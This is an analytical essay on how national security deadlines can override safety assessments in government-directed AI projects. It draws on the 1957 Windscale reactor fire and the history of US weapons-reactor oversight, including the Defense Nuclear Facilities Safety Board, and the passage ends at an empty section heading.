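# Can national security demands override safety assessment in government-directed AI projects?

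## What it means to override a safety assessment

A safety assessment is a technical judgement of how a system could cause unintended harm, how likely that harm is and what would reduce it. Governments ask for these assessments of reactors, aircraft and weapons, and of some of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that their agencies build or buy. They also sometimes want a project finished by a date that depends on a rival's progress. An assessment takes time and can lead to costly changes, and occasionally the assessors advise against going ahead. A government overrides a safety assessment when, on national security grounds, it proceeds without a required assessment, with one that officials have cut short, or against the assessors' advice.

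In its January AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), until recently the Department of Defense, tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers intend.

Whether national security demands can override safety assessment depends partly on which legal rules let an official set an assessment aside and who must sign. It also depends on how officials act, because those under a deadline do not always use a lawful route when one exists. Security concerns can also lead officials to want more testing, with good reason, if they fear theft, sabotage or an accidental detonation.

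### Who estimates, who decides, who delivers

Any risky project involves three roles. An assessor estimates the danger. An official decides whether to proceed, delay or stop. The programme, meaning the project's managers and engineers, does the work and answers for the schedule.

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) gives the classic account of how estimating a risk differs from deciding what to do about it. Congress ordered the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and other substances. The report uses "risk assessment" for the factual part: whether a hazard exists, how harm grows with exposure, how many people are exposed, and how large and uncertain the resulting risk is. It uses "risk management" for choosing what to do, which also involves engineering, economic, social and political concerns. Little of this is specific to chemicals.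 Someone assessing a missile or an AI model works through much the same list, and an official then weighs the result against money, time and whatever a rival is doing.

The committee conceded that the line is not clean. Evidence about a hazard nearly always has gaps, and the assessor has to choose how to fill them, for example by picking a mathematical model to estimate the effects of low doses from data on high ones. Such choices involve both science and policy. The committee wanted agencies to settle as many of them as possible in common guidelines, and to explain in each written assessment why the assessors had picked one method over another.

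The committee did not want to move the assessors into a separate body. After comparing arrangements at four federal regulators, it saw no clear advantage in any one structure, and it expected a separate body to respond more slowly to decision-makers' needs. Others have since concluded the opposite. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace the agency's present system to that recommendation. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people). She accepts the committee's conceptual distinction but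 argues for a team whose only job is to estimate risk, because the stakes are so high and because geopolitical rivalry could distort how everyone else in the project perceives danger.

The later writers are more convincing on this point, at least for security projects. The National Research Council committee studied agencies that regulate other people's products, whereas a weapons laboratory or a state AI project assesses its own, so the assessor works for the body that wants the product delivered. The committee was right that moving the assessor to a separate organization does not fix thin evidence, but pressure from an employer with a deadline is also a problem. NASA tries to deal with this by letting an individual raise a substantive objection through successive levels of management, as far as the agency's Administrator, according to its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

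American defence rules have let only more senior officials accept greater risks. *Element 7 "Accept risk and document"*, a page on the defence purchasing reference site AcqNotes, quotes the military's 2012 system safety standard. The standard requires the proper authority to accept a known risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the system's users must formally concur. The government keeps the supporting documents for as long as the system exists. According to a U.S. Air Force (2015) briefing, under the rule at the time the acquisition executive of the service or agency accepted high risks, an official at the level above the programme accepted serious ones, and the programme manager accepted medium and low ones.

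So for smaller risks, the manager who had to deliver the project also decided whether to accept the danger. The risk estimate determined who made that decision. If a high risk was recorded as medium, the decision moved from the top of the acquisition system to the manager with the deadline, without anyone having to be overruled.

### How far the state directs the work

Government control over AI comes in degrees, and the degree affects where an override happens and who can trace it.

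At one end of the range, an agency builds its own system, so the assessor, the official and the programme all belong to the state, and an override is an internal order. The extreme case is the single AGI project under direct government control that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

In a second arrangement, the government sets the specification and delivery date, and a contractor does the engineering. Either or both may have assessors. The government can override an assessment through the terms of the contract by dropping a test from the specification, so that the contractor, who might have run the test, is no longer paid to do so.

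Governments can also pressure a private developer that chose its own product and owns it. Officials can offer purchases, threaten to withhold them, or compel the company to cooperate. The main American instrument for compulsion is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and facilities and compel companies to accept contracts for the national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a literal reading might let the government claim so much computing capacity that no one outside its own project could train a leading model. She adds that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

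Agency projects and contract projects are both government-directed in the strict sense, because the state sets their aims or deadlines. A developer under government pressure is a borderline case. Suppose it drops a safety test because it expects to lose a government customer otherwise. The company made that decision and no official signed anything, but it would have run the test without the state's influence. Such overrides are the hardest to find in archives.

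### Five forms of override

A security demand can override a safety assessment in at least five ways. Ministers sometimes dismiss an assessment outright, but most of the ways are less visible. The examples here are invented.

An *exemption* is a rule that leaves a class of projects outside an assessment requirement from the start. For example, a testing law might cover every government AI system except those of the intelligence agencies. No one working on an exempt project has set a requirement aside, because none ever applied. An exemption still belongs on the list because whoever wrote the rule made the national security judgement for the whole class, before seeing the individual projects.

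A *waiver* allows a particular project to skip a requirement that would otherwise apply. For example, a ministry might excuse a drone-guidance model from field trials so that a brigade can have it by spring. Waivers are usually signed, but they may not include an estimate of what the trials would have found.

*Open risk acceptance against advice* occurs when an official knows the assessors' advice and openly goes against it. For example, assessors might find that a model sometimes mistakes friendly vehicles for hostile ones and ask for six more months, but the minister reads their report, records her reasons and fields the model anyway. Accepting risk is routine, since no useful machine is free of danger, and it is not an override when the assessors themselves consider the remaining risk tolerable.

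*Secrecy* can keep facts from the assessor or from the decision-maker. For example, a contractor's safety team might test a model as a tool for searching documents because no one on the team is cleared to know that it will help select targets. Their estimate may be honest but not cover the model's actual use. In other cases, the assessors know the danger, but secrecy keeps their report from the person who signs off. Both can happen without anyone lying, because of rules meant to keep secrets from an enemy.

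*Weakening the reviewer or the standard* changes the assessment before it begins. An agency might raise its permitted error rate from 1% to 3%, so that a model with a 2% error rate passes. Or it might keep the standard and remove half the staff who check compliance. Either way, the records look regular afterwards because the system was assessed and passed.

### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a system has a 2% chance of an accident that would cost 1,000 units. A known fix would cut the chance to 0.5%. The fix is then worth the reduction in probability multiplied by the cost of the accident:

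(2% − 0.5%) × 1,000 = 15 units.

Making the fix delays the project, and delay does harm too. If the official rates that harm at 10, the fix prevents more harm than it causes, and she makes it. If she believes a rival is close behind and rates the harm of delay at 20, she skips the fix. She knows she is running a 2% risk and has decided that avoiding the delay matters more.

In a second case, the harm from delay is still 10 units, but a manager presses the assessors to lower the reported chance of an accident from 2% to 1% before the report reaches the decision-maker. The fix now appears to be worth (1% − 0.5%) × 1,000 = 5 units, which is less than the harm from delay. She skips it, which is the right decision given the figures she has.

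| What reaches the official | Reported chance without the fix | Apparent worth of the fix | Cost of delay | Her decision | True worth of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest estimate, modest urgency | 2% | 15 | 10 | Make the fix | 15 |
| An honest estimate, high urgency | 2% | 15 | 20 | Skip it | 15 |
| A lowered estimate, modest urgency | 1% | 5 | 10 | Skip it | 15 |

The last two rows describe the same machine, with the same fault and the same 2% chance of an accident. In one the official has accepted the risk, while in the other somebody has hidden it from her, so she believes she has saved 5 units when she has lost 5. With delay at 10, even a small lie can reverse her decision, because any reported chance below 1.5% is enough.

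The same calculation applies to the other forms of override. Secrecy towards the assessors can lead them to the false 1% even if nobody pressures them. Under an exemption or a blind waiver, the official has no probability to weigh against the drawbacks of delay. Under a weakened standard, the 2% may still appear in an appendix while the summary she reads has the word "passed" in it.

An elected government should be free to take the risk in the second row, against the advice of people who understand the machine better, mainly because the decision depends on more than the machine. The assessors can defend the 2%, but they have no special knowledge of the 20, which depends on what a rival is building, what an alliance is worth and how much danger citizens ought to bear for either. Somebody has to weigh one against the other, and a government that voters can dismiss has a better claim to do it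 than a safety engineer does. This argument is weaker when some of the people exposed live abroad and have no vote, or when the decision is classified and voters may not hear of it until the officials concerned have died. Legislators or independent reviewers with clearance can partly stand in for them.

None of this applies to the third row, because it depends on an accountable person having weighed the danger, and no accountable person did so there. Whoever lowered the figure made the choice, with no mandate and probably no record. The problem remains even if the minister herself ordered the change. She then knows the true risk, but the operators, the legislature and her successor do not, and they cannot hold her accountable for a decision they cannot see.

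In practice, overrides are hard to identify because estimates also change for honest reasons. An official who questions whether an assumption is too pessimistic may be right. The problem is worse for AI because, as Hastings-Woodhouse observes, no established method exists for forecasting AI catastrophes and expert estimates vary enormously, so a figure of 1% may be as defensible as 2%. The National Research Council's demand for written reasons offers a workable test. In an honest revision, the decision-maker can read the old figure, the new one and the reasons for the change.

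### What to ask of each case

Cases differ in who assessed the danger, whether that person answered to the people responsible for delivery, who made the decision (not always the person named on the form), and what was recorded at the time. NASA's *NPR 8000.4C*, which covers the agency's own projects, requires formal processes for risk acceptance that are "clear, transparent, and definitive". If a government has followed similar rules, a historian can tell whether officials accepted a risk or concealed it. If it hasn't, there may never be a way to tell.

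The fourth question is whether the claimed urgency was real. In the second row of the table, if the loss from delay was really 10 rather than 20, skipping the fix wastes 5 units, as much as the altered estimate does. Overstating the threat therefore does the same damage as understating the hazard. It is fairer to judge the officials on the intelligence they had than on what the archives later showed, but one can still ask whether anybody tested the claim of urgency as hard as the assessors tested the machine.

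Finally, the outcome of an override is easy to misread. An official who takes a 2% risk of an accident that should never have been taken will still avoid one 98 times in 100. Over fifty such projects, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 64% without the fix and 22% with it. Yet in most of those projects, the people who skipped the fix will appear to have been right.

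## The Windscale reactors and the British hydrogen bomb, 1954–1957

Britain built its first reactors for making nuclear weapons material at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast in north-west England. From 1954 the government wanted to build a hydrogen bomb and test it before an international ban could come into force. The engineers at Windscale gave up one safety margin after another to supply the material, and in October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire. Arnold's *Windscale 1957* (1992) is the official history of the accident, written for the Atomic Energy Authority, the state corporation that ran the site from 1954. Most later writers rely on it.

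### Two air-cooled piles

The United States stopped sharing nuclear knowledge with its wartime allies in 1946, so Britain set out to make plutonium on its own. It built two reactors, then called piles, which started up in 1950 and 1951. The core of each was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels. The graphite acted as a moderator, slowing neutrons so that they split uranium atoms more readily and kept the chain reaction going. Operators loaded the channels from the front with cartridges, which were uranium rods about a foot long sealed in finned aluminium cans. The can kept air away from the uranium, which burns when hot, and the fins gave off heat. Each new cartridge pushed an old one out at the back into a pool of water, and chemists later extracted the plutonium.

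About two tons of air a second blew through the graphite and up chimneys some 400 feet high, carrying off 100 megawatts of heat from each pile, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Britain chose air cooling partly for safety. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, explains that a water-cooled reactor that lost its water might force an evacuation over a wide area, and Britain did not have the empty land. Finding and treating enough pure water might also have added two years to the project, so speed favoured air cooling too. But a fire in an air-cooled core would have plenty of oxygen and an open path to the atmosphere.

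### Tritium before a test ban

The Cabinet decided in 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb. The designers wanted tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily and can raise the yield of a fission explosion. It is very rare in nature, so it has to be made by exposing lithium to neutrons in a reactor. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing disarmament and a halt to nuclear tests, which might take effect as early as 1958. A new reactor would have come too late, so Windscale had to produce tritium as well as plutonium. Duco (2003), in *Nuclear accidents*, calls the Windscale reactors the bottleneck of the entire British defence programme.

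The deadline was real, since Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, about a year after Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test. It is harder to say what Britain would have lost by missing it. Russell, in *Britain's Chernobyl?*, argues that ministers wanted British bombs to deter the Soviet Union, but also to show that Britain was still a world power and a worthy partner for the Americans. They got that partnership in 1958, so by their own standards the hurry was worthwhile. People living near the piles, whom nobody consulted, might have judged it differently.

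### How the margins went

Windscale had been altering fuel cartridges to meet a timetable from the start. In 1950 managers found that Pile 1 would run better with less metal in the core to absorb neutrons, and decided to trim the cartridges' cooling fins. The fuel factory at Springfields should have done the work, but there was no time to send the cartridges back. Lowry (2017) quotes Arnold's account of how staff, including the deputy works general manager, Tom Tuohy, trimmed the fins at Windscale instead. Smaller fins absorb fewer neutrons but also shed less heat, so the change raised output by reducing the cooling margin.

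The tritium programme led to bigger changes. Lithium absorbs neutrons without releasing any, so a pile loaded with it tends to lose its chain reaction. Engineers compensated by adding enriched uranium, which contains more of the kind of atom that splits easily. They loaded the lithium as a magnesium alloy that burns readily, sealed in aluminium. When the weapons programme needed more tritium, they enlarged the inside of the cartridges so each held more material, and cut the fins back again. The core now ran hotter than its designers had intended.

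The first production run of tritium went well, and managers concluded that the extra heat hardly mattered, although one successful run was weak evidence for that.

The new loads also made the instruments less reliable. Operators tracked the core's temperature with thermocouples, which engineers had positioned for the original pattern of heat. The altered loads produced hot spots in places that had no sensors. Duco also cites shortages of staff, equipment and organisation, along with a poor grasp of the physics. He concludes that an accident was bound to happen sooner or later, though he concedes that he is judging with hindsight.

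### Energy stored in graphite

Neutrons passing through graphite knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal. A displaced atom stores energy and releases it as heat when it slips back. In hot graphite the atoms slip back all the time, so little energy accumulates. Much of the graphite at Windscale ran fairly cool, so the energy built up and could come out in a sudden burst.

The effect is named after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had worked on the American reactors. According to Batten (2011), in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*, Wigner warned the British about low-temperature graphite when he visited Britain. The British had little experience of their own with irradiated graphite. The United States was an ally, but its secrecy law kept the people assessing the danger in Britain from seeing most of what the Americans had learned.

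After unexplained rises in core temperature in 1952, the operators began deliberately releasing the energy stored in the graphite, which they called annealing or a Wigner release. They reduced the cooling and ran the reactor at low power until some of the graphite passed about 250 °C. Displaced atoms there slipped back into place and gave off heat, which triggered the same release in the neighbouring graphite. The operators could then shut the reactor down while the heat spread through the block. They had improvised the method and had no full operating manual for it, and over the years it became harder to release all the energy.

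### The fire of October 1957

The operators of Pile 1 began a Wigner release on 7 October. Parts of the graphite kept their stored energy, so the operators heated the core again the next morning. According to Batten, the temperature then rose faster than they expected, a uranium cartridge burst, and the exposed metal caught fire in the cooling air.

The fire burned for about two days before anyone knew about it. On 10 October the core temperature was still rising when it should have been falling, so the operators turned up the fans to cool the core, which fed the flames. Detectors in the chimney picked up radioactivity, and an inspection of one channel revealed the fire. The operators turned the fans up further to try to blow it out, but this made it worse. They also pumped in carbon dioxide, but not enough to put the fire out.

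By 11 October, about 11 tons of uranium were burning. The operators had kept water as a last resort because very hot metal can strip the oxygen from water and leave explosive hydrogen. They poured it in, and no explosion followed. Hampshire says that the water failed and that the fire died only after the operators switched off the fans, whereas World Nuclear News' *UKAEA works on Windscale* attributes the fire's end to the water. The operators did both on the same morning, so the effects are difficult to separate.

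The exact cause is still unclear, according to Arnold's findings as reported by Nuclear Engineering International. In a newsreel interview (Reuters, 1957), Sir William Penney, who led the official inquiry, blamed both people and equipment and spoke of "an error of judgment during a standard operation". His committee thought the second heating had come too soon and too fast and had probably burst a uranium cartridge, but a lithium-magnesium cartridge may have failed first.

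The cause of the fire affects how much of the blame belongs to the bomb programme. If a lithium-magnesium cartridge started it, the programme bears more of the blame, because those cartridges were in the core only to make tritium for the government. A badly timed heating seems more like the operators' mistake, but they were relying on badly placed sensors, and the core no longer matched the design the sensors were meant for because it had been changed to meet the demand for output.

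### Which warnings counted

Wigner's warning had some effect, since the British adopted annealing. But they could not easily change the design, and annealing carried its own risks.

Technical staff at Windscale objected to the flammable new loads, and objected again when the engineers shrank the fins a second time. Their superiors dismissed the objections both times. Nobody seems to have estimated the likelihood of a fire in the altered core, so senior officials had no estimate to review and accept. Of the five forms of override, this most resembles a weakened standard, except that the standard was weakened gradually and perhaps no single person saw the total change.

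Sir Christopher Hinton, the engineer who had built the Windscale plants, told an American audience in October 1953 that it was essential to know more about reactor safety and the effects of an accident. In July 1956 Viscount Thurso asked in the House of Lords what the government knew of accidents at North American plants and whether British plants were insured. The Marquess of Salisbury replied that there were new safeguards, but that the Authority followed the government's practice of not insuring its plants. Batten treats this as a failure to face the question of compensation. The practice also left the state without an outside assessor who had money at stake. An insurer would probably have sent its own engineers and charged more for a reactor with trimmed fins and a core full of lithium.

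The chimney filters are the main exception. While the piles were under construction, the physicist Terence Price pointed out that a cartridge might break open at the back of the core, catch fire and send radioactive dust up the chimney. Others at the meeting where he raised this thought the problem too difficult, and the minutes did not mention it. Sir John Cockcroft, the head of the atomic research establishment at Harwell, heard about the concern and insisted on filters. By then the builders had started the chimneys, so the filters, which engineers called "Cockcroft's follies", had to go at the top, at great expense.

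During the fire, the chimney filters trapped roughly 90% of the escaping radioactive material, according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*. Other accounts give a figure of 95% of the dust. The filters trapped much less of the iodine, a good deal of which escaped as vapour.

Cockcroft was no more expert than Price on this point, but he was senior enough to get the filters built. The filters also cost money and delayed construction somewhat, but they did not reduce plutonium output afterwards. The staff who objected to the tritium cartridges were asking for something harder, because safer cartridges meant less tritium before the deadline, and they had no one as senior as Cockcroft to overrule their managers.

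### What the fire released

The main danger outside the site was iodine-131, which settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland of anyone who drinks it. The long-standing estimate of the release was about 740 terabecquerels, or 20,000 curies, but research published in *Atmospheric Environment* in 2007 raised it to about 1,800 terabecquerels. According to Astraea's *New data underpins need for pragmatic precaution on nuclear*, the study found that the fire released twice as much radioactive material overall as scientists had thought. The fire also released polonium-210, a material used to set off atomic bombs, but early public accounts left this out.

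The authorities did not evacuate anyone. They banned milk from an area that IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* puts at 500 square kilometres, and poured the milk away for about a month. They could have turned it into cheese or butter and stored it, since iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days and almost all of it within two months. Devanney, citing Arnold, says that officials considered this but rejected it because they feared how it would look.

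Researchers estimate deaths by multiplying small doses across a large population by an assumed risk per unit of dose. Russell gives a range of 100 to 240 cancer deaths, and another widely quoted estimate is about 190 cancers, roughly 100 of them fatal. Nobody has found those cases in health records. Devanney summarises a 2016 study by McNally and colleagues, who compared thyroid cancer among people in Cumbria who were under 20 at the time of the fire with rates elsewhere in England. They found a slight excess, but a similar one among Cumbrians born between 1959 and 1963, after the iodine had gone. Neither was statistically significant once they allowed for clustering. McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues, in *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*, followed 470 men for 50 years after they had fought the fire or helped clean up. They found more deaths from circulatory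 disease than national rates would predict, but no measurable harm from the fire itself.

The calculations and the surveys can both be right. A hundred deaths over several decades would be two or three a year in a country where cancer killed more than 100,000 people annually, too few for any survey to detect. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that harm stays proportional to dose even when doses are very small, and the National Research Council wanted assessors to explain such choices in writing.

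### The report that Macmillan withheld

The Authority appointed a committee of inquiry on 15 October with the approval of the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Penney chaired it, and the other members were the deputy director of Harwell and two professors from the Authority's own panel of engineering consultants (Hansard, 1957). Penney was a capable physicist, and his committee criticised the Authority. But he also directed the weapons establishment at Aldermaston, which needed the tritium, so he was investigating an accident at a plant that supplied his own organisation.

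When the MP Harold Davies asked for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident, Macmillan answered that one difficulty was that all the real experts worked for the Authority "in one way or another" (Hansard, 8 November). Any secret state programme is likely to have this problem. If the government employs everyone who understands a technology, it has to train or hire independent reviewers long before it needs them.

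Penney's committee took evidence from 17 to 25 October and reported on 26 October. Its interviews fill 234 pages of transcript, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*. On 25 October, Macmillan ended talks in Washington where President Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to relax the 1946 secrecy law. The committee's report clearly described the failings behind the accident. Richard Wakeford, the editor of the journal that later printed the report, says in a statement reproduced by EUTERP that Macmillan kept it from the public because those failings could endanger the resumption of nuclear cooperation.

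Macmillan instead gave Parliament a White Paper with what he called a "less technical version" of the report. He told the Commons that the accident had happened during routine maintenance and that no special experiment, civil or military, had been under way. This was accurate about the Wigner release, but he did not tell MPs that the core also held cartridges for the hydrogen bomb. Britain exploded its first fully successful hydrogen bomb over the Pacific later that day. A fortnight later, a peer who had no means of checking the published account praised it in the Lords as "very frank", according to Hansard.

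The full text became public in January 1988, and the *Journal of Radiological Protection* printed it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017). The transcripts came out even later.

Macmillan's secrecy can be defended on the grounds that the people who could act on the report, those at the Authority, had all of it, and that cooperation with the United States resumed in 1958. But secrecy also protected the government. Russell argues that ministers shifted the blame to the "misjudgement" of the pile operators, and for thirty years outsiders could not check that account against the full findings on organisation and equipment. Voters never got to judge whether the tritium had been worth the danger, and by 1988 most of the ministers responsible were dead.

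### An inspectorate that could not inspect Windscale

Both piles closed for good. Macmillan asked the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck to chair three committees on the technical lessons and the Authority's organisation. The Authority then set up its own health and safety branch, whose staff were separate from the production managers but worked for the same corporation.

The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act of 1959 required operators other than the Authority to hold a licence to run a commercial reactor. The government created the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, within the Ministry of Power, to enforce the licences. The inspectors answered to a different minister from the one responsible for the Authority. They mainly oversaw the civil power stations, which Macmillan had assured the Commons could not have an accident like the one at Windscale.

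The Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority and government departments, so the inspectors had no licensing power over Windscale, the research reactors at Harwell and Dounreay, or the weapons establishment at Aldermaston. Windscale came under the licensing system only in 1971, when a new state-owned company, British Nuclear Fuels, took over most of the site. The Authority's remaining sites followed in 1990 and Aldermaston in 1997.

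## American weapons reactors and the creation of an independent safety board

From 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission both made nuclear weapons material and judged whether its own plants were safe. Led by five civilian commissioners, it owned every production reactor and controlled the technical information. Like Britain's Atomic Energy Authority at the time of the Windscale fire, it employed or paid most of the people who understood the dangers. The weapons plants got an independent safety reviewer only in 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). Four of the board's five seats are now empty, and in 2026 the Department of Energy began refusing to give it documents.

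### A producer that judged its own safety

The armed services said how many weapons they needed, the president approved a programme, and the Commission had to supply the plutonium and tritium. *Atomic Shield*, an official history by Hewlett and Duncan, covers the new production goals that followed the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and the further demands of Congress and the military in the summer of 1951. The Commission had to explain any missed goals to the president, but no outside body had the power to object if it ran a reactor too hard.

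In 1954 a new law told the Commission to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1961 the Commission removed its regulatory staff from the control of the general manager, who ran operations, and two years later it moved them to offices in a different town. Critics still thought the regulation was lax, and in 1974 Congress abolished the Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and the Department continued both to make material for bombs and to approve its own safety arrangements.

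### Teller's committee and the Hanford reactors

The Commission did have internal critics. In 1947 it formed the Reactor Safeguard Committee to evaluate the reactors that its laboratories and contractors wanted to build. The chairman was Edward Teller, a physicist who later helped invent the hydrogen bomb. In the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, he recalled that the committee was "about as popular—and also necessary—as a traffic cop". The committee could only give advice.

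The committee had the most influence before construction began. It told the Commission to put experimental reactors at a remote site instead of at an existing laboratory, according to the Idaho National Laboratory, which developed on the site the Commission then chose.

Hanford, in Washington state, was a harder case because three reactors already stood there and the country had no other source of plutonium. They used graphite to slow the neutrons, as Windscale's did, but river water cooled them. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so if the supply failed, the chain reaction would speed up just as the fuel lost its cooling. Teller's committee worried about this from its first reviews. The reactors had no strong outer shell, so a melted core could have spread radioactive material over a wide area.

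In 1950 the committee set out a rule for how far the public should live from a reactor without such a shell. If P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts, the distance in miles is

R = 0.01 × √P.

Engineers designed the first Hanford reactors for 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts, so the rule gives a radius of 5 miles. Because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the rule makes the empty area proportional to the reactor's power.

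The Commission kept the reactors running and built more. It followed the committee's advice to keep settlers off the Wahluke Slope, land across the Columbia River that farmers wanted to irrigate, but then opened part of the slope in 1953 and more in 1958. Over the same years, engineers raised the reactors' power by pumping more water through them and improving the fuel. By the 1960s the three oldest could each run at about 2,000 megawatts, eight times the design level. The committee's rule gives a distance of 14 miles for a reactor of that power. At that level, each reactor produced about eight times as much plutonium as it was designed to, and its core held about eight times as much short-lived radioactive material.

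The risk to the public may have risen less than eightfold, because Hanford also added backup shutdown and cooling systems. The last of the eight reactors of this general type closed in 1971, and none had the accident that Teller's committee had feared. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the eight ran for a total of roughly 140 reactor-years. Even with a 1% chance of disaster in each reactor-year, there would have been about a one in four chance of no disaster.

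### The reactors stop

By the 1980s the Department of Energy's weapons plants were old, and some lacked finished safety analyses. After examining eight of them, GAO (1986), the auditing office of Congress, told the Department to complete and approve its analyses for all high-hazard facilities. The Department reported in September 1987 that every existing high-hazard facility had an approved analysis.

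The Department could have a document about a reactor without understanding the reactor. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington asked the National Academies to review 11 of the Department's larger reactors. The National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987) covered the four that made weapons material. The reviewers came mainly from commercial and naval reactor work, so they had relevant expertise but had not built the plants they were judging. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), they concluded that the Department had failed to assure safety and could not rule out a severe accident. Neither the Department nor its contractors fully understood how the reactors would behave in such an accident, or whether the safety systems could cope. Department officials conceded many of the shortcomings.

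Nobody had a sound estimate of the risk of a severe accident at these reactors, so no official could have openly accepted that risk. That October, a House panel concluded that conditions at the weapons plants put workers' lives at risk, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. According to the same article, critics said that the Department was essentially regulating itself and allowed shortcuts forbidden at commercial plants. Ron Wyden, then a congressman from Oregon, was among those proposing an independent agency to oversee the weapons plants.

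Hanford's last production reactor stopped in 1987, and the three at Savannah River, in South Carolina, stopped in August 1988. Operators at Savannah River had kept manipulating one reactor after it began to behave unexpectedly, according to Physics Today. The United States could no longer make new tritium for its warheads. That autumn the Department also closed a plutonium building at Rocky Flats in Colorado after three people were exposed to radioactive material. Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* described alarm in Washington that the stockpile might be in jeopardy. Herrington assured President Ronald Reagan that the Department could still make bombs, and the Department hoped to restart a Savannah River reactor as early as late December.

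The restart took far longer. Engineers modified the reactors, and the staff went through long retraining. By 1991 the Department had decided to restart only the K Reactor, keep a second in reserve, and close the third permanently. In December 1991 the K Reactor leaked radioactive water into the Savannah River, which delayed the restart again. The reactor ran briefly in 1992, and the Department put it on standby the next year. The restart had cost more than a billion dollars, and the reactor never returned to regular production.

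### Was the shortage of tritium real?

Tritium decays unusually quickly for a weapons material. Half of any stock decays in 12.3 years, a loss of about 5.5% a year. Technicians therefore have to refill a warhead's tritium from time to time, although they can reuse tritium from retired warheads.

During a halt from August to late December 1988, decay would have reduced the tritium stock by about 2%. How soon this led to a shortage depended on the size of the reserve, which was secret. If the arsenal stayed the same size and the Department held 10% more tritium than the warheads needed, the surplus would last about 20 months. With 25% more, it would last four years.

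But the arsenal changed size. The table compares the number of warheads in the stockpile, a figure the government later declassified, with the tritium that would have remained from 1988 without new production.

| Year | Tritium left, % of 1988 | Warheads (rounded) | Warheads, % of 1988 | Tritium per warhead, 1988 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100 | 23,200 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 84 | 19,000 | 82 | 1.0 |
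| 1993 | 75 | 11,500 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 1998 | 57 | 10,700 | 46 | 1.2 |
| 2003 | 43 | 10,000 | 43 | 1.0 |

The calculation is rough because it assumes that every warhead needs the same amount of tritium and that technicians recovered all the tritium from retired ones. For the first three years, the tritium and the arsenal shrank at about the same rate. Then the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts to their arsenals, and 50 percent more tritium was available for each remaining warhead. The surplus lasted about ten years. In 2003 a civilian power reactor in Tennessee began irradiating rods to make new tritium. The forecast shortage had by then been delayed by about 15 years, and the K Reactor was not needed to address it.

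Officials in 1988 could not have known this, and they were right to want a new source of tritium eventually. Their case for hurrying back to the old reactors was much weaker. A few months of delay would have meant a small, predictable loss of tritium, while nobody at the Department could estimate the chance of a severe accident. It would have been reasonable to lose 2% of the tritium in order to assess that risk.

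### A reviewer without a veto

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988, a month after the Savannah River shutdown, and the board began work on 18 October 1989, according to DNFSB (1991). The law gives the board five members, all nuclear safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They do not answer to the managers of the weapons plants or to the energy secretary.

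The secretary kept both roles, however. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, quotes the law's description of the secretary as "operator and regulator" of these plants. The board's staff inspect facilities, read documents and sit in on meetings. If the board finds a serious problem, it can send the secretary a formal recommendation, but it must assess the risk and whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. The secretary must answer in public, as Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* explains, but may reject the advice. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

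The board has no power to stop work, which arguably makes it of little use. But a veto would let five appointed engineers block the production of warheads, and few governments would allow that. Congress instead left the secretary free to reject the board's recommendations. It is hard to take a risk quietly this way, because each rejection puts the danger, the proposed remedy and the name of the official who refused it on the public record.

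Reviewers also have influence long before they publish anything, because managers may fix a problem to avoid reading about it in a recommendation. This makes the board's record hard to measure. In the 1990s the board turned to dismantling warheads and dealing with what was left over from the arms race. The DNFSB's fifth annual report mentions bulging waste containers and ruptured drums. The board also pressed the Department to adopt what the DNFSB's *Eighth Annual Report* calls an Integrated Safety Management System, under which a plant identifies the hazards of a job and puts controls in place before anyone starts work.

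In 2019 the board recommended safety improvements at the Savannah River tritium plant, where an earthquake could start a fire and expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. The Department rejected the recommendation, which shows the board's limits. The board then required an annual report on the upgrades that the Department was making anyway, so the recommendation still led to some scrutiny. The board did not receive the report due in April 2026.

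### A board with one member

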